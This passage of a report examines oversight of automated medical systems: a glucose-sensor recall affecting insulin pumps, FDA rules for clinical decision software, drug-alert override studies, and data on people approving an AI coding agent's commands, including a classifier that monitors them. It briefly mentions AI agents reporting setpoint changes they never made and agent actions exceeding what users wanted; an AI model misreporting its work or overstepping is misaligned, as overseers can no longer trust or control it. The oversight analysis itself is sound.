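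According to Innolitics, after 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5 switches to a fallback mode that delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin. It returns to full automatic control when a valid reading arrives. This cautious response to a lost connection doesn't help if the sensor keeps sending wrong readings that look valid.

### Glucose sensors that read too low

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. The company traced the fault to one of several production lines. The fault affected about 3 million sensors in the United States, and Abbott estimated that half had already expired or been used. The company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States.

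By 7 January 2026, serious injuries had risen to 860 and the number of deaths had not changed, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Abbott called the events "potentially associated" with the fault, so the fault may not have caused all of them. Other events may have gone unreported.

The FDA and Abbott both describe harm from people's own decisions. Someone who believes their glucose is low may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin. But automated pumps also used these sensors. *Safety notice*, on Luxembourg's health portal (santesecu.public.lu), lists the CamAPS FX app, which controls the YpsoPump insulin pump, among the apps used with the recalled sensors. *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a notice from the New Zealand primary-care network Pinnacle Health, explains that false low readings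 can make this system deliver less insulin. The patient's glucose can then rise very high while the sensor still shows a low value.

Automated dosing was therefore one way the fault could injure people, but the published totals don't show how often it did. Pinnacle Health mentions intensive-care admissions for ketoacidosis in New Zealand but doesn't say how many of those patients used pumps.

A simple model shows what a false low reading does to a closed loop. Suppose the sensor always reads too low by the same amount:

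reading = true glucose − error

The algorithm adjusts insulin until the reading matches the target, so

true glucose = target + error

If the target is 110 mg/dL and the glucose reading is 80 mg/dL too low, the patient's true glucose settles at 190 while the screen shows 110. A larger error may be worse because the algorithm can't reduce insulin below zero. Once it has suspended the pump, glucose can keep rising.

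Requiring the user's approval would probably not have helped, because a sensible user would agree to suspend insulin at a reading of 60. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler similarly continued treatment because the display showed that almost no dose had been delivered.

Limits on the maximum dose don't help here either, since the error leads to too little insulin. They are more useful against false high readings, which make the algorithm deliver too much. A different recall of Libre 3 sensors, in September 2024, involved readings that were too high. The American College of Physicians lists severe hypoglycaemia as a possible consequence and says two injuries were reported. A minimum dose could in principle protect against false lows, but it would also give insulin to patients whose glucose really was low.

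A separate measurement, usually of a drop of blood from a finger, would have exposed the fault. High glucose is treatable if someone finds it early enough, so the case fits the scheme's combination of a reversible effect and a hazard that the system can't observe. *Milijuni senzora za mjerenje šećera povučeni nakon smrti pacijenata*, the Croatian newspaper Večernji list's account of reporting by NBC News, describes Angela Ivery, a 71-year-old woman whose sensor repeatedly warned of dangerously low glucose. She went to the emergency department several times before she heard about the recall, and a finger-stick test there showed that her glucose was normal. The account also covers a lawsuit over the death of Michael Ford, who had type 2 diabetes and died eight days before Abbott's US warning. His son alleges that a wrong reading contributed to the death.

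### When to check the sensor

Abbott tells users to take a blood measurement when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. Vandhna Sharma, an endocrinologist quoted by WTOP News, recommends a finger-stick whenever the sensor shows a low value. Users following her advice would have caught many of the false lows, but only if the reading was low enough to prompt a check. In the example above, the faulty sensor shows 110, so the user would have no reason to check until the high glucose caused symptoms.

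These instructions also fit poorly with the purpose of the Libre 3 systems, which are meant to replace blood tests in most treatment decisions, according to the FDA's recall notice. People whose sensors work well for years have good reason to stop testing, and they then lose the measurement that could reveal a fault. A finger-stick at a fixed time each day would find errors that cause no symptoms, but an error could go unnoticed for up to 24 hours. A pump user who stops receiving insulin can develop ketoacidosis within hours, because pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin and little of it remains in the body once the flow stops. Pinnacle Health therefore also advises checking ketones, an early sign of ketoacidosis, whenever the patient is unwell.

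Readings could be compared automatically with those from a second sensor, but this would mean wearing and paying for two devices. The second sensor would need to come from a different production line, since two from the same line might share a fault and give similar wrong readings.

The Abbott fault came to light only after many patients reported false low readings. Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025), its letter to customers, says the company learned of the problem from these reports. Its public announcement credits internal testing, which may have followed them. Monitoring users' reports can protect later users of a product, but it can't prevent the injuries already reported.

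### Getting a warning to every user

After Abbott identified the fault, the warning still had to reach each person wearing an affected sensor. On 28 November 2025, Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, published *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)*. In it, Medsafe told health professionals that they did not need to contact patients, because the patients would have received a message in their app.

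That assumption was too optimistic. Pinnacle Health later reported that health services were contacting about 1,800 users as part of a national incident response. Some patients had apparently not received or not understood the earlier warnings, and suppliers had probably sent out some faulty sensors after the recall. Večernji list describes a similar case in the United States, where an endocrinologist found that a patient had left hospital with a sensor from a recalled batch. The doctor arranged a replacement and warned the hospital to remove its remaining stock.

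The timing condition therefore applies to recalls as well as to alarms. A patient may need to read the message, find the sensor's serial number, enter it on a website and wait several days for a replacement. An app could instead compare the serial number with the recall list and refuse readings from an affected sensor. That would be a kind of interlock that takes effect without the patient reading anything. The app would also need a safe fallback, such as basal insulin and regular finger-sticks, because suddenly losing all readings is also risky.

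### US controls and the record of a dose

US law treats software that calculates automatic insulin doses as a medical device, but some software that only advises clinicians falls outside device law. On 13 December 2019, the FDA created a category for interoperable automated glycemic controllers (section 862.1356 of its device regulations). "Interoperable" means the software can work with sensors and pumps that are separate products. Devices in this category are in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and must meet special controls as well as the general ones. The special controls are binding, unlike the recommendations in the closed-loop guidance.

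According to the FDA, such a controller uses readings from a glucose monitor to increase or reduce the insulin from a compatible pump. For the suspend-only category, the FDA adds that the devices must be able to have their commands "sent, received, executed, and confirmed". Confirmation serves the same purpose as the Korean guard's reading back of each setpoint. It shows that the pump carried out the command, but the command may still have been wrong for the patient.

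Dividing the system into separate products also makes it harder to determine who acted. One company may make the sensor, another the algorithm and a third the pump, while a clinician chooses the settings and the patient enters the meals. In the false-low case, the algorithm and the pump could both work exactly as designed and still harm the patient. An investigator therefore needs to know what each part reported and did.

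For closed-loop devices in general, the FDA's guidance recommends logging the system's variables, changes of mode, adjustments, interventions by clinicians and everything the user enters. It also recommends keeping any other information needed to find the cause of a failure. Suppose a patient develops ketoacidosis overnight. The log might show these entries:

| Time | Sensor reading | Action | User input |
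|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 74 mg/dL | Basal insulin reduced | None |
| 01:30 | 68 mg/dL | Basal insulin suspended | None |
| 03:00 | 70 mg/dL | Suspension continued | None |
| 06:40 | 72 mg/dL | Suspension continued | Blood test entered: 390 mg/dL |

Every entry before 06:40 is consistent with a system protecting its user from low glucose. The blood test reveals the fault. Without it, an investigator might blame the algorithm for withholding insulin or the patient for ignoring symptoms. The record should also include the sensor's serial number, to connect the case to the recall, and the name of whoever last changed the settings.

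Hospitals need an especially complete record, because staff may treat a patient who is already wearing an automated system. A new international position statement recommends that people with diabetes often be able to keep using their closed-loop systems in hospital when it is safe and appropriate, according to a news item of 28 September 2026 in Breakthrough T1D's *FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensor update*. If a nurse injects four units of insulin and nobody enters them into the system, the algorithm will calculate the next doses as if the patient had never received them. The log will then accurately record the pump's insulin but omit the injection that made the total dose too high.

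## When a clinician's review keeps software outside US device law

Software that recommends a drug dose to a doctor might not count as a medical device under US law, because in December 2016 Congress exempted some tools that only advise health professionals. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, found in the U.S. Code under *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. Developers can sell qualifying software without FDA clearance and don't have to follow the FDA's device rules on updates and injury reports, so it is left to the clinician to catch a bad recommendation.

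The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. This edition, dated 29 January, replaced one from 6 January and made a small correction. Like the FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices, it isn't binding.

### The four conditions

Software has to meet all four conditions to qualify. The examples in this table come from the FDA's guidance.

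| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern from a sensor | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines | Uses data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
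| Supports or makes recommendations to a health professional | Ranks several treatments | Gives a definitive diagnosis, or advises a patient |
| Enables that professional to review the basis independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation | Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without the full studies |

"Health professional" includes nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. Many tools that work with monitors fail the condition on data. For example, software that checks a glucose monitor every 30 minutes and warns the doctor about low glucose is a device, even though a person decides what to do about the warning.

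### Why a click is not a review

The FDA recommends that, to meet the condition on independent review, developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. It should put the most useful information first to avoid overloading the clinician.

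Suppose an AI agent recommends doses of apixaban, a blood thinner that people with an irregular heartbeat take to prevent strokes. The usual dose on the US label is 5 mg twice a day, reduced to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. One patient is 82 and weighs 70 kg, and the last creatinine result on file, from four months ago, is 1.2 mg/dL, so the agent recommends 5 mg. But a test today would show 1.6 mg/dL. The patient should get 2.5 mg, and the higher dose increases the risk of bleeding.

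A doctor who sees only "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and a "Sign" button cannot find the error. If the screen also shows the label's dosing rule, the patient's age, weight and serum creatinine, and the date of the creatinine test, the doctor can notice the old result in seconds and order a new one.

Both doctors might click "Sign", but only the second screen gives them a basis for review. The statute's condition concerns what the developer intends the software to let a clinician do, and a button alone doesn't let anyone check a dose. In the table's depression example, the FDA assumes that the clinician has enough time and training to assess the studies. The software is still a device because it doesn't supply the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. In another example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases but doesn't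 adequately disclose which facts from the patient's record it uses or which ones influenced the result. Adding a confirmation button to either product wouldn't give the clinician the missing information.

The condition also doesn't require proof that any clinician read the explanation, so a developer can meet it by displaying a clear explanation, even if doctors click past it.

The reasons a language model gives may also not reflect how it reached its answer. The Korean agents reported setpoint changes they had never made, and a dosing agent could likewise cite a test result that isn't in the record. The guidance mentions AI techniques as one possible method behind a recommendation, but it has no separate test for whether a model's stated reasons are genuine. The apixaban screen should therefore take the patient's values from the record and the rule from the label, not from the agent.

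### Urgent decisions and advice to patients

In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the condition on independent review, because the clinician probably won't have time to check the basis for its recommendations. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can therefore stay outside the FDA's oversight, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours cannot. A tool that warns a doctor prescribing digoxin, a heart drug, that the patient's potassium is low can also stay outside oversight, while one that detects likely digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device.

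Developers can still sell tools for urgent decisions, but they have to comply with device law, which usually means giving the FDA evidence that the software works before doctors use it. This division is sensible because a doctor treating a stroke can't make up for weak evidence by reading a validation study at the bedside.

Patient-facing software falls outside the exemption because the statute covers only recommendations to a health professional. The reasoning is that professionals are trained to judge the basis of a recommendation, and most patients aren't. The FDA's example is an app that calculates a mealtime insulin dose from the carbohydrates, glucose reading and planned exercise that a person enters. The app is a device even if it shows all its arithmetic. Under a separate policy, the agency chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient apps.

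### What changed in January 2026

Critics in industry and Congress argued that the 2022 edition of the FDA's guidance added conditions that were not in the statute and that these conditions held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The most important change concerns software that recommends only one option. The FDA still regards a specific treatment instruction as failing the condition on recommendations, but it now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such software may still legally be a device, so its developer depends on a policy that the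 FDA could withdraw without Congress changing the law.

The FDA still considers urgency and automation bias, but now under the condition on independent review instead of the condition on recommendations. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore still a device. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA removed its discussion of both from the condition on recommendations and concludes that this widens the exemption, which overstates the change. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) more accurately describes a move from one condition to the other. It also notes that developers can now give a shorter account of their methods, as long as the clinician can still understand the basis of the recommendation.

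The FDA made these changes without first inviting public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for policy changes that were more than minor.

### One agent that suggests, drafts or places an order

The apixaban agent could suggest a dose with its reasons, draft an order for a doctor to sign, or place the order itself.

The version that suggests a dose has the best claim to the exemption. It uses ordinary medical information and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA also accepts software that recommends how to use a drug in line with its current label. The label gives a single dose for this patient, so recommending only one shouldn't be a problem. Whether the exemption applies is less clear if the agent departs from the label, perhaps because the patient has had a recent bleed. Doctors could then reasonably disagree about the dose,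 and it would be harder to argue that an agent offering only one was just making a recommendation.

None of the FDA's examples covers software that drafts an order, and the FDA treats the closest examples differently. A set of standard orders from which a clinician chooses can be exempt. Software that writes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment can avoid enforcement if a clinician is expected to review, revise and finalise the plan. But software that uses scans to create a radiation treatment plan is a device, even though a clinician reviews the plan. Using scans would be enough to make the software a device, but the FDA also objects that the plan is a specific treatment directive.

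Software that drafts an order probably has a reasonable case for staying outside device law if the draft appears with the patient's values and the drug label's rule, and if changing the dose is as easy as signing. The case is weaker if the doctor has to click a link to see the reasons. An inattentive doctor can also prescribe the wrong dose from a draft with one click, whereas a suggestion still requires the doctor to enter the dose.

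An agent that places the order itself doesn't fit the exemption, because no clinician receives a recommendation to review first. A pharmacist may check the order before dispensing the drug, and the FDA counts pharmacists as health professionals, but the agent would be sending the pharmacist an order rather than a recommendation. The statute's separate exemption for electronic patient records covers functions such as storing and transferring the equivalent of a paper chart, but excludes software that analyses records to treat a patient. Without either exemption, the agent would almost certainly meet the general definition of a device, which includes products intended to treat disease.

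If one product offers all three versions, the U.S. Code bars the FDA from regulating an exempt function as a device but lets the agency consider how that function affects the rest of the product. A hospital's agent could therefore be exempt for its suggestions but not for its orders.

The FDA is considering how to regulate software that acts more independently. In August 2026 it invited comments on a discussion paper, described on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper doesn't change policy, and the agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper ranks software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat without a doctor ranks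 below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. The paper also proposes testing whether agents stop for a human before irreversible actions.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The same question arises in Utah's prescribing pilot. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports ranking devices by independence and consequence, and wants to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

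It is unclear how much experience the FDA has with such products. Innolitics says that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, a narrow product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol determines the treatment. But MedTech Dive later reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### Approval for changes to the product

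If the apixaban agent is a device, its developer also normally needs to make a new FDA submission before releasing a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under section 515C of the Act, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the changes the developer expects to make, how the developer will test each one, and what risks the changes could bring. Updates within the plan don't need another submission.

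For example, the plan might let the developer retrain the agent on newer patient records if the new version gives the label's dose in at least 995 of 1,000 test cases and never gives double the correct dose. Extending the agent to warfarin, a blood thinner with very different dosing, would need a new submission. The plan serves much the same purpose as management of change in an industrial plant.

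However, if the agent runs on another company's language model, the developer may not control when that model is updated. Innolitics says the FDA has asked for comments on this problem. Innolitics advises developers to negotiate fixed model versions and advance notice of changes, and it has proposed repeating a performance test every night to detect unannounced updates.

Device law places no such check on an exempt agent and doesn't require its developer to tell users when the model changes. A doctor could spend a year learning which of the agent's suggestions to trust, then unknowingly start using a different model. A hospital can require notice in its contract with the developer.

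### Signatures, logs and injury reports

An order carries the name of the clinician who signs it, even if an agent drafted it. Medicare's conditions for hospitals, in 42 CFR 482.24, require the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, to date, time and authenticate each order. The Drug Enforcement Administration's rules in 21 CFR part 1311 are stricter for controlled drugs such as opioids. Someone else may enter an electronic prescription, but only the prescriber may sign it, using two proofs of identity such as a password and a hardware token. Prescribers may not share these credentials, so giving them to an agent would defeat the rule.

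Electronic health records usually log who opened or changed a patient's record and when. The log for the apixaban order might show that Dr Lee signed for 5 mg at 09:14. That entry would be accurate, but it would make the order look like Dr Lee's own mistake. The hospital's system should also save the agent's draft, the agent's version and the four-month-old creatinine result that the screen showed.

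If the agent is a device and a patient is seriously hurt, 21 CFR part 803 determines who has to report it.

| Who | What they must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a software developer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, to the FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries, to the FDA and the manufacturer; certain malfunctions, to the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
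| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Doctor's office, individual clinician or patient | Nothing, but they may report voluntarily | None |

The duty to report applies when a device may have caused or contributed to the harm, including through user error. If a patient bled badly after Dr Lee signed the wrong dose, the signature alone would not excuse the hospital or the developer from reporting it.

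If the agent is exempt, part 803 doesn't apply. The same injury might appear only in the hospital's own records, as a prescribing error. Another hospital using the same agent might never hear of it, much as the clinics that used the Therac-25 struggled to learn about one another's accidents.

### Whether clinicians have time to check

The main argument for the exemption is that it gets useful tools to doctors sooner. A reminder about a blood test or a warning about two drugs that interact can prevent harm, and a small developer may not be able to afford the evidence that device law requires. Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the January revision, said the agency was getting out of the way of tools that doctors find useful, according to Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026). Supporters can also point out that doctors already use textbooks and guidelines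 without FDA approval, and that a doctor has a licence, knows the patient and is responsible for the decision.

Critics can reply that many clinicians are too hurried to review anything properly. The FDA warns that automation bias can also make people miss problems the software didn't mention, and that the bias is worse when a decision is urgent. But a heavy workload can leave as little time as an urgent decision. A doctor with 60 draft orders and half an hour has 30 seconds for each, even if none of the patients is in danger. The FDA assumes in its examples that the clinician has enough time, but its guidance sets no minimum and recommends usability testing only in some cases. Studies of hospital drug alerts give a better idea of how carefully clinicians check in practice.

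In thirty seconds, a prescriber may be able to compare three values with the label's rule and notice an old test date, but can't judge how the developer validated the agent. A hospital committee of pharmacists and doctors could examine the validation once, before anyone uses the agent, and leave each prescriber to check only the facts about the patient. Dividing the review this way would make the prescriber's part realistic, though the exemption doesn't require it.

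The U.S. Code also lets the FDA bring an exempt function back under device law if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The agency has to publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. It must consider, among other factors, whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation. But developers and hospitals don't have to report injuries from exempt software, so the FDA may have little evidence for that finding.

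## Drug-safety alerts and the quality of human approval

The US exemption for advisory software relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. Hospitals have decades of experience with a similar check. Their electronic ordering systems interrupt doctors who enter a risky drug order and make them cancel or confirm it. Doctors confirm most of these orders. Many of those confirmations are correct, so the confirmation rate can't show how carefully doctors checked.

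A drug-safety alert warns a doctor about an order the doctor has proposed, whereas at an approval gate the doctor reviews an order that an agent has proposed. Studies of alerts therefore show how people respond to frequent interruptions. Newer trials, in which researchers gave doctors wrong advice from a language model, show how well people catch a machine's mistakes.

### How an alert fires

A basic alert system compares each new order with the patient's record and a list of known dangers, such as two drugs that interact. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a 1,995-bed teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium. The software compares a new drug with everything prescribed for the patient within seven days before or after. Doctors and pharmacists at the hospital sorted the interactions into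 three tiers. For a "very severe" interaction, the doctor must type a reason and enter a password to continue. A "severe" one produces a pop-up that needs no reason, and the rest appear in an on-screen ribbon that doctors can consult or ignore.

Overriding an alert means going ahead despite it, so it has the same effect as clicking "Approve". The log records the same click whether a doctor overrides an alert because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or because the alert looks like the twenty before it.

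For some alerts, a careful doctor's only sensible response is to override them. In Leuven, a very severe alert fires when a patient stops one blood thinner on Monday and starts another on Wednesday, although the two drugs never overlap. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a new patient's home medicines. It fires if the doctor opens the list of those medicines before the pharmacist has finished with it.

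### Override rates and justified overrides

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, compared the overrides with guidelines and the patients' charts, and judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
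|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |

The ranges are wide partly because the studies examined different alerts and used different criteria for an appropriate override. Reviewers within each study agreed well with one another, but this shows only that they applied that study's criteria consistently.

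The Leuven study is larger and more recent. Over two years from January 2019, doctors wrote 4.2 million prescriptions, received 38,409 very severe alerts and overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists later reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no reason to act on 96.8%. Half of all the alerts concerned a newer type of blood thinner prescribed around the same time as another blood thinner, and doctors mostly explained that the patient was switching. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of these overrides and found that most of the doctors were right. Only 88 involved a patient who was still prescribed both drugs and was therefore at risk of serious bleeding. The doctors accepted the pharmacist's recommendation in all 88 cases.

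Override rates can be similar even when the decisions are much worse. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78.2% of them, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. Prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5%, while the others averaged 70%. Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many, could explain this difference. Another possible explanation is that the prescribers with the most alerts treated more patients with long-term kidney disease, whose drugs set off the same warning at every visit.

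Doctors consider the patient's circumstances when they respond to alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall. They overrode 60% when the patient already had such a painkiller on record, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient did not. Clicking through alerts without reading them would not produce that difference. It doesn't prove that the overrides were safe, though, because a patient can tolerate a drug for months before it causes harm.

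### Harm after an inappropriate override

Only five of the 23 studies in the review looked at adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine). All five found more of these events after inappropriate overrides. In one of them, researchers followed patients in six intensive care units at a single institution and examined 2,448 overridden alerts from 712 patient encounters. Becker's Hospital Review reports that reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate, and that the inappropriate ones were linked to a sixfold increase in adverse events. That comparison includes both potential and definite events.

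Injuries from overridden alerts seem to be rare. An earlier study of intensive care found seven adverse drug events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts, according to PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017). These events were also more likely when the override was inappropriate. But all of this evidence is observational. Patients whose doctors overrode an alert inappropriately may have been sicker to begin with, so heeding the alerts might have prevented fewer injuries than the sixfold figure suggests.

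In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes 24,849 drug-interaction alerts, of which doctors accepted 40%. Its reviewers selected 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Even in this group, they judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

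Doctors can also trust software too much. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease care, cites an experiment in which wrong alerts led doctors to make more prescribing errors overall. A language model's advice may be harder to doubt than an alert because it comes in fluent prose with reasons.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI course that included practice in critically evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received unmodified recommendations, while the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six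 cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The average understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in each of the three cases with faulty advice. But a model that is wrong half the time is a severe test, and a working doctor might soon stop consulting it. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice made physicians do worse than they would have alone.

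Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

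The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, is also common. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had started with the wrong answer adopted the system's correct one in 64.3% of cases. Those who had started with the right answer kept it in 64.6% of cases when the system was wrong. After seeing the AI's answers, physicians corrected 110 of their own and changed 23 from right to wrong, but they would have gained more by accepting the AI's answer only when it was correct.

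Citations affected both kinds of mistake. When physicians thought that a cited source supported the system's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they did so in only 2 of 25. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged for themselves whether the source gave support, so a persuasive answer may have influenced both that judgement and the decision to switch. The result still matters for the apixaban screen described earlier, because a reassuring citation could make a doctor more likely to approve a wrong dose. Showing the drug label's rule helps only if the rule leads to the recommended dose and the doctor works through it.

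Evidence from ordinary practice is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in clinics, in which researchers tried to identify which notes came from doctors who had help from a chatbot. They did little better than chance, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But if doctors occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion, their notes as a whole would hardly change, so the trial doesn't contradict the results from Pakistan.

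### How often people approve an agent's commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. However, users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

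A high approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer is careless, because most commands may be fine. If 30 of 1,000 commands are unsafe, a perfect reviewer approves the other 970, or 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 commands at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the unsafe ones. Telling these reviewers apart requires some commands that are known to be dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a second AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

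Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, which it published when announcing that the classifier would replace most prompts by default. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so developers might do better on their own code. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because every tester worked under the same conditions.

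The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. Calculations of the benefit of dual approval, such as the one for industrial plants above, can likewise overstate it if the reviewers find the same cases difficult.

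Frequent prompts also encourage people to remove the approval step. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some time bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for operating-system commands. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the classifier missed 17%, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

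### Reviewing 200 proposals or 20

If people check less carefully when they have more to check, fewer gates might catch more errors. Suppose a hospital's AI agent proposes 200 changes to drug orders a day, and two of them are harmful. Pharmacists who review all 200 catch 70% of the harmful ones and miss

2 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.6 a day.

Now suppose that software selects 20 proposals for review and lets the rest through. On average, the 20 include 1.5 of the two harmful proposals. With fewer to read, the pharmacists catch 95% of the harmful ones they see. They miss 0.075 a day, and another 0.5 never reach them:

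1.5 × (1 − 0.95) + 0.5 = 0.575 a day.

The improvement is only one harmful proposal every 40 days, but the reduction in work is much larger. If the pharmacists have 100 minutes a day for this task, they can spend five minutes on each proposal instead of 30 seconds. The extra time also makes a higher catch rate plausible.

The result depends on the selection:

| Proposals reviewed | Harmful ones among them | Share of those caught | Harmful ones missed a day |
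|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 2 | 70% | 0.6 |
| 20, good selection | 1.5 | 95% | 0.575 |
| 20, weaker selection | 1.2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 20 at random | 0.2 | 95% | 1.81 |

To do as well as the full review, the selection has to include at least 1.47 of the two harmful proposals. The comparison also depends on how good the full review is. If pharmacists who read everything caught 90% of harmful proposals, they would miss only 0.2 a day, while the selection would miss at least 0.5 even if they caught every harmful proposal among the selected 20. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would miss 1.73 a day by reading everything, and even the weaker selection would be a great improvement.

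A selection rule can fail for the same reason as the agent. In the apixaban example, a rule that flags high creatinine would let the order through, because the last result on file was normal. A rule that flags any order based on a kidney test more than three months old would send it to a pharmacist.

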